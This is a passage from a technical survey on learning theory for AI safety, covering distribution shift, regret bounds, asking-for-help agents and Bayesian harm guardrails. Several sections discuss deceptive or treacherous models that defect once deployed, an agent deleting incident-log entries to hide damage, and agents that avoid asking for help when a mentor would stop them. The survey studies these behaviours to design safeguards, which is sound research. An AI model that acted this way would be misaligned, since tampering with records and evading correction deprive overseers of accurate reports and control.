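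The method makes no assumption about the deployment inputs, but it needs a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits. Even then, any learner of this kind needs time exponential in the number of features d to learn rules in which adding a feature can never turn a "yes" into a "no". For these rules, ordinary PAC learning takes time exponential in only about √d.

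Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to neural networks in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and polynomials of them rarely take extreme values. The guaranteed running time grows steeply with depth. They also assume that the correct outputs in deployment aren't too extreme, and prove that some such assumption is necessary. These networks predict a single number, so the result is far from a certificate for a language model.

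Rejecting whole populations is no easier than rejecting single inputs when the training distribution can be anything. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove this by converting one kind of learner into the other. A learner that rejects a population has distinguished training inputs from deployment inputs. The conversion repeats this on smaller and smaller regions to separate those the learner accepts from those that contain almost only deployment inputs, and it declines inputs in the latter. The hardness results for PQ learning therefore also apply to rejecting whole populations, even for *halfspaces*, which answer "yes" when a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. But if the learner can also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, it can learn halfspaces efficiently, with no assumption about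 either distribution. A developer who pays graders to label specially written prompts has this kind of advantage.

None of these learners can detect a change in the correct answers. Completeness requires them to accept whenever the inputs look the same, so they would accept a population for which a regulator has just withdrawn a drug. When no candidate is perfect, the guarantees therefore include λ from the Ben-David bound, the best candidate's combined error on the two distributions. Earlier guarantees allowed an error of λ plus the lowest training error. If the best candidate errs on 5% of each distribution, λ is 10% and the allowed error is 15%, even with no shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the training-error term. Its learner accepts only if, for every candidate f, its classifier disagrees with f on deployment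 inputs at most ε more often than f errs in training. Applying this condition to the candidate that achieves λ shows that the classifier's deployment error is at most λ + ε, or about 10% in the example. The learner can check the condition without deployment labels, although λ remains unknown.

### What abstaining costs

In the hospital example, no prompt is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in the test, so an assistant that declines 0.1% of test prompts declines at most 2% of the hospital's. The limit from total variation is much looser, at 19.1%. But there is no useful limit for prompts in a language missing from the training data, and the assistant may decline them all. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals can fall unfairly on some groups, and give the example of face-classification software trained mostly on light-skinned people. In such cases, they recommend collecting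 more diverse data or not using machine learning.

Another drawback is that Rejectron needs a batch of deployment inputs before it can select which ones to decline, while chat users expect an answer within seconds. A company could run it each night on the day's prompts and use the result the next day. This would limit how long an attacker can exploit one error, but it wouldn't prevent the harmful answers given before the nightly run.

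The theory also treats declining as harmless. This is plausible for a safety judge that can pass a case to a human reviewer, though at a million cases a day, a 3.4% rejection rate would mean 34,000 reviews a day. It is less plausible for an agent in the middle of a task. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of declining each step, it will stop at least once in most 100-step tasks, and some of those stops will leave a database half-migrated or a payment half-made. The agent could ask a person for help and carry on, but only if someone is available and the agent recognises when to ask.

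### Catastrophic inputs

All of these guarantees allow some errors, but Paul Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* (2016) concerns events so bad that we aren't willing to let them happen "even a single time". An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript and a reward. During training, an *oracle* (a person, perhaps assisted by AI) can judge whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic, but there is no time to consult it during use. One catastrophic transcript in use counts as complete failure, so we describe a learner by its probability of ever failing this way and its total reward if it doesn't.

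An average-case bound doesn't limit the worst case, which is what matters for adversarial inputs. Even if no user is trying to cause a failure, a 99% chance of no catastrophe in a billion independent uses requires a rate of about one in 100 billion per use. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 billion trials without a catastrophe. An input that ordinary users would never type adds almost nothing to the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it at once.

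Robust risk can express the stricter standard. Let U(x) contain every possible input, and let the loss be 1 for any catastrophic action and 0 for any other, regardless of the original prompt x. The robust risk is then 1 if even one input causes a catastrophic action, and 0 otherwise. Finding such an input by random sampling proves that the risk is 1, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is 0.

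With unlimited calls to the oracle, developers could run the agent in every possible environment before each episode, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no catastrophes remain. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections. But there are too many environments to search, since a 100-word prompt from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. *Adversarial training* replaces the search with a second model that is rewarded for provoking catastrophes. If it fails many times in a row, the developers hope that real-world inputs won't cause a catastrophe either. Christiano doesn't think this can work on its own.

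The framework assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objects that no such policy exists if the oracle judges only outcomes, since some environments produce a disaster regardless of what the agent does. Christiano's definition partly answers this objection, because a transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent makes a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could reasonably be expected to handle. But the oracle then has to judge decisions, which is harder than recognising disasters. *Online Learning 2*, a later theoretical treatment, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but acknowledges that they are hard to meet. They include a known input distribution and a training phase in which failures do no harm.

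The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe without finding a catastrophic input. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a model to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, it is 1%. Estimating the probability therefore requires understanding how the features are related, and the estimate still applies to a chosen distribution of inputs. In the center's experiments, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers.

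## Guarantees for data in any order

Every bound so far refers to some distribution of inputs, even if an attacker may then change them. *Online learning* needs no distribution. The learner handles cases one at a time, and its guarantee holds for every sequence of cases, including one that an attacker composes while watching the learner. But the guarantee only limits how much worse the learner does than the best fixed rule on the same cases.

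### Regret

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes online learning as a series of rounds in which the learner receives a question, predicts the answer, sees the correct answer and suffers a loss. Suppose a filter decides whether to refuse each request, and a reviewer then reveals the right decision. The filter can draw on a class H of fixed rules. Its *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in H for those T requests.

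This definition needs no distribution, because both totals are sums over the requests that arrived. If the requests suddenly become harder, they become harder for the fixed rules too. A learner has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round tends to zero.

No learner can achieve this without some restriction on the adversary. Suppose H contains only "always refuse" and "never refuse". An adversary who waits for each decision and then declares the opposite correct makes the learner wrong in all T rounds. One of the two rules is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least T/2. Shalev-Shwartz, who attributes this result to Thomas Cover, gives two ways to avoid it. One is to assume that some rule in H is always right. The other is to let the learner choose at random and require the adversary to fix the answer before seeing the choice.

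### Halving and weighting

If some rule is always right, the learner can use the *halving algorithm*:

1. Keep every rule that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. Predict the answer that most of these rules give.
3. When the correct answer arrives, discard the rules that got it wrong, and return to step 2.

Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, because the majority was wrong. The perfect rule always survives, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With 1,000 rules, that is at most 9, however many requests the sequence contains. A learner that followed an arbitrary surviving rule could make 999 mistakes.

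If no rule is perfect, halving can discard them all. The weighted version only reduces a rule's influence:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. Pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. Multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), for some small η, and return to step 2.

The expected regret is at most ln|H|/η + ηT/8, which is smallest at η = √(8 ln|H| / T), where it equals

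√( ½ T ln|H| ).

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 186, or under 0.02 per round, so if the best rule makes 500 mistakes, the learner makes at most about 686 on average.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at |H|. After T rounds, the total is at least the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηM), where M is the number of mistakes that rule made. By Hoeffding's lemma, a round in which the learner errs with probability p multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Multiplying these factors over all rounds and taking logarithms gives the bound. The i.i.d. proof used the same lemma, but applied it to randomness in the data rather than in the learner's own choices.

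The two bounds are also similar in size. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 i.i.d. prompts, the earlier margin is 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. So for a small class, dropping the i.i.d. assumption loses little accuracy, provided someone supplies the correct answer after every round. But the i.i.d. margin limits a model's risk on future prompts, while the regret bound limits the total loss of a learner that keeps changing, not the chance of an error on the next prompt.

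If some rule is nearly perfect, the learner can do much better than √T. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that a close variant makes at most (1 + ε)M + ln|H|/ε mistakes on average, where ε sets how strongly it penalises errors. If the best of 1,000 rules makes 20 mistakes, then with ε = 0.4 the learner makes at most about 45 on average, however long the sequence is.

The simplest form of retraining always switches to the rule with the fewest past mistakes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that this method doesn't have low regret in general. For example, the two rules might be "always refuse" and "never refuse", with ties going to "always refuse". If the correct decisions alternate, starting with "don't refuse", the learner is wrong every time, because after each decision it switches to the rule that will be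 wrong next. Following either rule throughout would be wrong only half the time.

### Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension

Bounds that depend on the logarithm of the class size are useless for infinite classes, and a finite VC dimension isn't enough to give a guarantee for arbitrary sequences. The standard counterexample is the class of thresholds on a line. Suppose each request has a score between 0 and 1, and a rule flags the request if its score is at least some cut-off. One cut-off classifies every request correctly, but the learner doesn't know which.

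This is easy when requests are i.i.d. The learner flags a request only if its score is at least as high as the lowest score that has needed flagging so far. It errs in round t only if the new request needs flagging and scores lower than every earlier request that did. By exchangeability, the probability that the newest of t requests is the lowest-scoring one that needs flagging is at most 1/t, so the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8.

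An adversary can force a mistake in every round. In the strategy that *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) describes, the adversary always picks the midpoint between the highest score it has called harmless and the lowest it has called harmful, then declares the learner's prediction wrong. Some cut-off in the remaining gap still fits every answer, so over 10,000 rounds the learner makes 10,000 mistakes while a perfect rule makes none. A learner that predicts at random is still wrong half the time if the adversary picks each answer by a coin flip.

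The *Littlestone dimension* measures how long an adversary can keep this up. It is defined using trees of questions in which the answer to each question determines the next. A class *shatters* a tree if, for every path through it, some rule in the class gives all the answers on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree with equally long paths that the class shatters. An adversary who follows such a tree and always contradicts the learner forces one mistake per level.

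If the Littlestone dimension is finite and some rule is perfect, a learner can keep its mistakes to at most that number. It works like halving, but it splits the surviving rules by the answer they give and predicts the answer whose group has the higher Littlestone dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least 1. If it didn't, both groups would have the same dimension as the whole set had before the mistake, and joining their shattered trees under the current question would give a shattered tree one level deeper than that dimension allows.

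The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂|H|. For thresholds on a line, the VC dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) gives this gap as the main reason to study cases between i.i.d. and fully adversarial data. With only c possible cut-offs, the Littlestone dimension is log₂ c rounded down. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval* (2026) derives this by splitting the remaining cut-offs in half. A learner can therefore learn a cut-off stored as a 64-bit number with at most 64 mistakes.

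A milder restriction on the adversary makes the VC dimension sufficient again. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes *σ-smooth* inputs. The adversary chooses a distribution for each input, but no region may get more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. After 20 rounds of the midpoint attack, the gap is less than a millionth of the line, so with σ = 0.01 the next input lands in it with probability at most 0.01%.

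All these bounds also rely on correct feedback, which is hard to supply when an AI system knows more than its supervisors. One proposal is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges the transcript. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat this as online learning in which the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. For every constant d above 1, they construct problems that lead to d mistakes with a perfect judge but on the order of dk if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning with Littlestone dimension d, the learner makes about k + √(kd) + d mistakes if k of the answers it is given as feedback are wrong. For d = 10 and k = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 140 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for debate.

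### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano has used regret to argue that distribution shift is affordable in some settings. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much, so that only its average behaviour over a long period counts. His argument has four premises:

1. No single decision can change the expected final outcome by more than a small amount ρ, provided the system behaves well afterwards.
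2. Developers keep collecting data and retraining, and the system can't corrupt this process. At most k decisions pass before a model trained on the latest data replaces the old one.
3. The training objective scores the decisions that actually arise correctly.
4. Training on this objective has low regret, growing like √T, relative to an aligned model.

The total cost of using this system instead of an aligned one is then on the order of ρk√T. When users' requests change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses grow large. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1, k is 1,000, and the system makes 100 million decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The bound is useful only when T is well above k², because below k² it exceeds the cost of getting every decision wrong.

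Christiano doesn't expect the first premise to hold in practice. He uses it to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes. He also doesn't think that low stakes would make AI safe. Even if safeguards split every large change into thousands of small steps, things could gradually go wrong when people couldn't understand the steps. The third premise would fail in that case, and retraining can't fix it. If users start to request work that graders can't judge, training on more of those requests teaches the model to satisfy the graders.

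A single irreversible error breaks the first premise. If one decision can destroy $1 billion, the same formula gives a bound of $10 quadrillion. Even an action that does less damage in the outside world breaks the second premise if it disrupts the retraining, and every later decision then goes uncorrected.

The fourth premise is unproved for neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has a √T regret bound when the loss is convex. A loss is convex if averaging two settings of the parameters never gives a loss above the average of their losses, and neural networks' losses don't have this property. Christiano acknowledges that the proof is missing, but he expects networks to adapt about as well as the bound suggests because he knows of no experiments that contradict this.

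The weighted method doesn't need convexity in the parameters, but it has to keep a weight for every possible network. Even with unlimited computing power, its bound for a network with a billion 64-bit parameters falls below one mistake per round only after 22 billion rounds. Networks may adapt much faster than this, since they also generalise far better than their i.i.d. bounds suggest. So the case for constant retraining rests on experience with past shifts, which a new kind of shift may not resemble.

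Hubinger objects that online learning is more like ordinary training than it looks. At step t, the developer deploys a model trained on steps 1 to t − 1. A model that defects only when it has a real opportunity can therefore do so at step t, just as it could after a single long training run. In his view, constant updating doesn't make such a model less likely to arise.

Updating may still affect when a model defects. One reply to Hubinger was that a deceptive model that is updated often risks being modified, which could make it harder for the model to defect. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but doubted that delaying defection would help, because an early, recoverable defection would serve as a warning. None of this contradicts Christiano's argument, which assumes there are no catastrophes, but it does mean that a regret bound can't justify that assumption.

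### Policy regret

Low regret can also hide harm that the learner caused. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed rule on the inputs the learner received, even though following that rule might have led to different inputs. Suppose an assistant gives a rude first answer, and the user responds to everything afterwards with useless, hostile messages. If no rule could do well on those messages, the assistant's regret is close to zero. Regret doesn't account for the much better conversation a polite assistant would have had.

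Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* instead. Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the actions up to that round, and let x₁, …, x_T be the learner's actions. For a fixed alternative action y, the two definitions compare the learner's loss in round t, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), with different quantities:

- Ordinary regret uses fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), the loss from switching to y in that round only.
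- Policy regret uses fₜ(y, …, y), the loss if the learner had played y from the start.

In both cases, the regret is the sum of the differences over all rounds, for the y that makes the sum largest. The two definitions are equivalent if the adversary ignores the learner's past actions.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the learner is equally likely to start with either. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the first action was A, and to 0 if it was B. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's average total loss is about 5,000, while always playing B would have given a total loss of zero. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because after the first round both actions always have the same loss. A learner could lower its ordinary regret by seeking actions that make every alternative equally bad.

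Low policy regret is possible if the adversary's losses depend only on the current action and the last m. The learner holds each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and treats the block's average loss as one observation. Earlier actions can affect only the first m rounds of a block, so most of the average reflects what a constant action would cost. If the underlying algorithm has regret R(J) after J observations, the policy regret is at most

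τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For two actions, a million rounds and m = 10, the standard algorithm EXP3 has ordinary regret of at most about 3,100, or 0.3% per round. With blocks of 400 rounds, the bound on policy regret is about 88,000, or 8.8% per round. The policy regret bound depends on the adversary eventually forgetting past actions, so it doesn't cover permanent effects such as a deleted database or a lost customer.

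Christiano's argument avoids this flaw because his measure of a decision's value includes its effects on everything that follows. But nobody can compute that value when the decision is made, so developers have to train on estimates.

### Learners that ask for help

Trial and error can't prevent an irreversible mistake. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, a learner with no other information can only guess. Several researchers have therefore studied learners that can ask a person before they act.

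*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) introduces a setting in which an agent can hand any single action to an advisor. The agent starts with N hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which is true. The advisor never enters a *trap*, which is a state that permanently lowers the achievable reward, and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent repeatedly picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act.

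Over a horizon of H steps, the regret is on the order of H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is on the order of H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, 100 million steps would give a regret of 1% per step and 100 delegations. The agent can end up doing much better than the advisor, who only has to be safe and occasionally right. But the regret bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so it is about 32 times larger for ten hypotheses and 32,000 times larger for a thousand. The proof also requires finitely many states, which fits language models poorly because they rarely see the same conversation twice.

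Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow infinitely many situations. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's chance of never causing a catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, but it can ask a *mentor* what to do. Its regret is the mentor's chance of never causing a catastrophe minus its own. This regret has to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, whereas ordinary regret only has to approach zero when averaged over the rounds.

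Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general, even with i.i.d. inputs. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a chance of causing catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000. The mentor always knows which action is safe, but the agent can't use an answer about one section to infer the safe action in another. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the risky action about 450,000 times and has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

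The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth. It also requires *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r from the current one, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most Lr, for some constant L. The agent runs a weighted vote over policies, which learns from occasional questions to the mentor and so rarely makes mistakes. Before following the vote, the agent checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks for help if not. This check limits how much any mistake can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

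*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves the bounds and extends them from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Suppose a single number describes each situation and T is 100 million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 1%. It asks for help about a million times, which is 1% of the rounds. The loss of reward is also about 1% per round. This loss compares the agent's reward in the situations its own actions lead to with the mentor's reward in the situations the mentor's actions lead to, so it includes what an agent loses by ruining its prospects early, even if the agent does as well as possible afterwards.

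The number of questions grows quickly with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of rounds with a question is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over T = 100 million rounds, this is 1% for n = 1, 43% for n = 10 and 91% for n = 100. Reaching 1% with n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ rounds. The agent currently learns only from its questions, so starting from existing data could reduce these numbers. Bayesian methods are an alternative but are often intractable in complex environments.

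The algorithm must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs that nobody has. The proof covers an agent that follows this algorithm, not a trained network that has learned to ask for help. A network with goals of its own might not ask when the mentor would stop it from pursuing them.

When a mentor is unavailable or too slow, the agent can do nothing instead, if that is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives an algorithm that acts only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. It has low regret when inputs are i.i.d. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

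## Bayesian bounds on harm, with and without i.i.d. data

A Bayesian learner can consider several theories about the world and treat an action as risky if any theory that still fits the data predicts harm. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues instead measures how far a situation is from familiar ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for the Bayesian approach, first for i.i.d. data and then for data in which each observation may depend on all earlier ones.

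### Theories and guardrails

A *theory* here assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The learner starts with a *prior* weight for each theory. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, which can be any event that either happens or doesn't. A *guardrail* estimates this probability before the agent acts and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

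Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers proposes a clean-up command. Theory A has a posterior of 90% and gives a 0.1% chance that the command destroys data. Theory B has a posterior of 10% and gives a 50% chance. The weighted average is 5.1%, which is about a tenth of the true risk if B is correct. Using the highest estimate from any theory would be safe, but for almost any action, some theory on a long list will predict disaster. The guardrail therefore needs a rule that excludes some theories but never the true one.

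### When the data are i.i.d.

Suppose the observations are i.i.d., the list of theories is countable, no two theories give the same distribution, and the true theory has a positive prior. The true theory's posterior then converges to 1 with probability 1, so after some number N of observations it always has the highest posterior.

This makes a simple rule safe. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability. In the example, the products are 0.0009 for A and 0.05 for B, so it uses B's 50%. After N observations, no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, so its harm probability must be at least as large too.

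The theorem gives no value for N, and one cannot tell from the data when N has been reached. On average, each observation adds the KL divergence between the true theory and a rival to the logarithm of the posterior odds in favor of the true theory. Suppose an action causes harm 2% of the time, while a rival theory with 99 times the prior weight puts the rate at 1%. The odds should become even after about 1,200 trials of the action. If the two rates are instead 2 and 1 in 10,000, it takes about 119,000 trials.

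An agent that learns as it acts rarely produces i.i.d. data, but developers can get such data by running a fixed policy many times and sampling from the recordings.

### What survives without the assumption

Without i.i.d. data, the posterior may never converge to the truth. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two theories. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives a 5% chance that the first observation is a 1, while the other gives a 100% chance. If the first observation is a 1, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.05%. It stays there because both theories give the same probabilities for everything the learner observes afterwards. The two theories may still differ on whether an untried action is harmful.

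The posterior is unlikely to fall much further than this. The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior.

1. Let q(z) be the probability of the next observation z under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, observing z multiplies the true theory's posterior by q(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z)/q(z).
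2. Since the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability q(z). The expected multiplier is the sum of q(z) × m(z)/q(z), which is a sum of m(z) and so at most 1.
3. W therefore never rises in expectation, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*.
4. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. W starts at 1/prior, so with probability at least 1 − δ it never exceeds 1/(δ × prior).

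The true theory's posterior then never falls below δ times its prior. The proof doesn't need independence, because q and m can depend on all earlier observations and on the agent's own actions. The two-theory example shows that the limit is nearly exact. For δ = 0.05, the limit in that example is 0.05%, and the posterior has a 5% chance of falling almost that far.

A guardrail can use this limit to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the guardrail always keeps the true theory with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is then at least the true harm probability, at every step and for every action. This rule is safe from the start, with at most a δ chance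 of ever failing during the agent's lifetime, whereas the i.i.d. rule becomes safe only after an unknown number of observations.

The drawback is excessive caution. With a prior of 0.01 on the truth and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. Each kept theory has at least a fraction α of the kept theories' total weight, so there can be about 2,000 of them to check. A theory with a posterior of 0.05% can block an action by assigning it a 90% chance of harm, even though the theory adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the weighted average probability of harm. More data may not help, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

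A weaker version of the bound does not use the ranking. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the prior. In the server example, the bound would be 0.05 times 2,000, or 100, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small bandit game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a known list of ten random bits, and all arms share a hidden list of ten bits. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

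The game suits the theory well. It has only 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts with a prior of 1/1,024 on each, including the true one. The data aren't i.i.d., because the agent shifts towards arms it expects to give high rewards.

Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 1 rejected few actions, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions this game violates, was about as cautious as the rule with a low α.

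For δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires α below 0.00005. The guardrail then starts with all 1,024 lists, including the one with ten 1s, under which every arm gives its highest possible reward. This probably explains much of the guardrail's caution. The episode also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm, so the agent can't collect the data that would rule out such a list.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because the threshold applies to each action separately. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

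A separate test, with randomly chosen actions and no rejections, compared the estimates with the true harm probabilities. For larger values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true probabilities more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50% chance of harm, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

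### If the true theory is not on the list

Both guarantees fail if the truth has a prior of zero, even when the data are i.i.d. Suppose a coin is fair, but only two theories have any prior weight, and they put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%. Each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.5, with heads favouring the first theory and tails the second. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the wrong theories. The odds will keep reversing forever. If heads represents harm, the guardrail will report a risk of 40% for long periods, although the true risk is 50%.

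With i.i.d. data, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. These may not be the theories that predict harm most accurately, because an error about a rare disaster usually adds little to the divergence.

Without i.i.d. data, the true theory must also give the right probabilities for changes in users' requests and for attackers' responses to the agent. Distribution shift no longer violates the theorem's assumptions, but only because one theory on the list already describes it correctly. A list of all computable theories would cover very many possibilities. However, under a description-length prior like the one for safety judges, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be even smaller. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether theories that explain only part of the world would suffice. *Safety from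 Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) likewise proves safety relative to a Bayesian posterior and leaves open whether that posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

### Tampering with the record of harm

The learner usually sees a record of harm, such as an incident log, rather than the harm itself. Two theories might differ only in whether their harm variable means that harm occurred or that the log recorded harm. While the log is accurate, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. If the agent damages data and then deletes the log entry, the first theory wrongly predicts an entry, and the posterior shifts toward the second, which concerns only the log.

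The guardrail may still prevent the first act of tampering. For a small enough α, it very probably keeps both theories as long as the log has been accurate. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, that theory assigns a high harm probability to any action that would corrupt the log, and the guardrail rejects the action. This protection depends on how well the theory predicts which actions would corrupt the log. Once tampering has happened, the data no longer come from the first theory, so the guarantee no longer applies to that theory.

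### Imitation that asks for help

The α rule for keeping the most plausible theories first appeared in work on imitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that acts in a single, endless episode, unlike DAgger and the other imitation methods discussed earlier, which use episodes that restart. The theories it keeps are models of a human demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and with the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30%, and asks the demonstrator the other 20% of the time.

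The supermartingale argument shows that the true model is always kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. While it is kept, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues also prove that questions become rarer over time. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the question probabilities, over all steps, is at most

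A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0005, the bound is about 4 × 10¹³, which allows a question at every step for the first 39 trillion steps. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether it can be improved.

The imitator did far better in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients. With about half a million possible models, it asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Most steps involved no client; when there was a recommendation to make, the imitator asked about 4% of the time.

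Another theorem bounds the probability of events that are unlikely under the demonstrator, but the bound is very loose. With two actions and the same w and α, the bound for an event within 100 steps is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause. It does not protect against the demonstrator's own mistakes.

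### Objections to the imitation result

The discussion of the post that introduced the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, focuses on *treacherous* models, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would serve their own ends. One commenter imagines N models with equal priors. One is correct, and each of the others is wrong at a different moment. The imitator can't tell these moments apart in advance, so it may have to ask the demonstrator N times. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1 divided by the true model's prior, whereas the errors of ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with the logarithm of that quantity.

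Cohen replied that real data should quickly eliminate most wrong models, because few would fit the data so well. After that, the number of questions would depend on how much more weight the treacherous models have than the correct one. Another commenter sketched a method for a demonstrator who never acts at random. If the treacherous models have a total prior probability of at most 1%, and the correct model has at least 0.001%, the method needs on the order of 1,000 questions.

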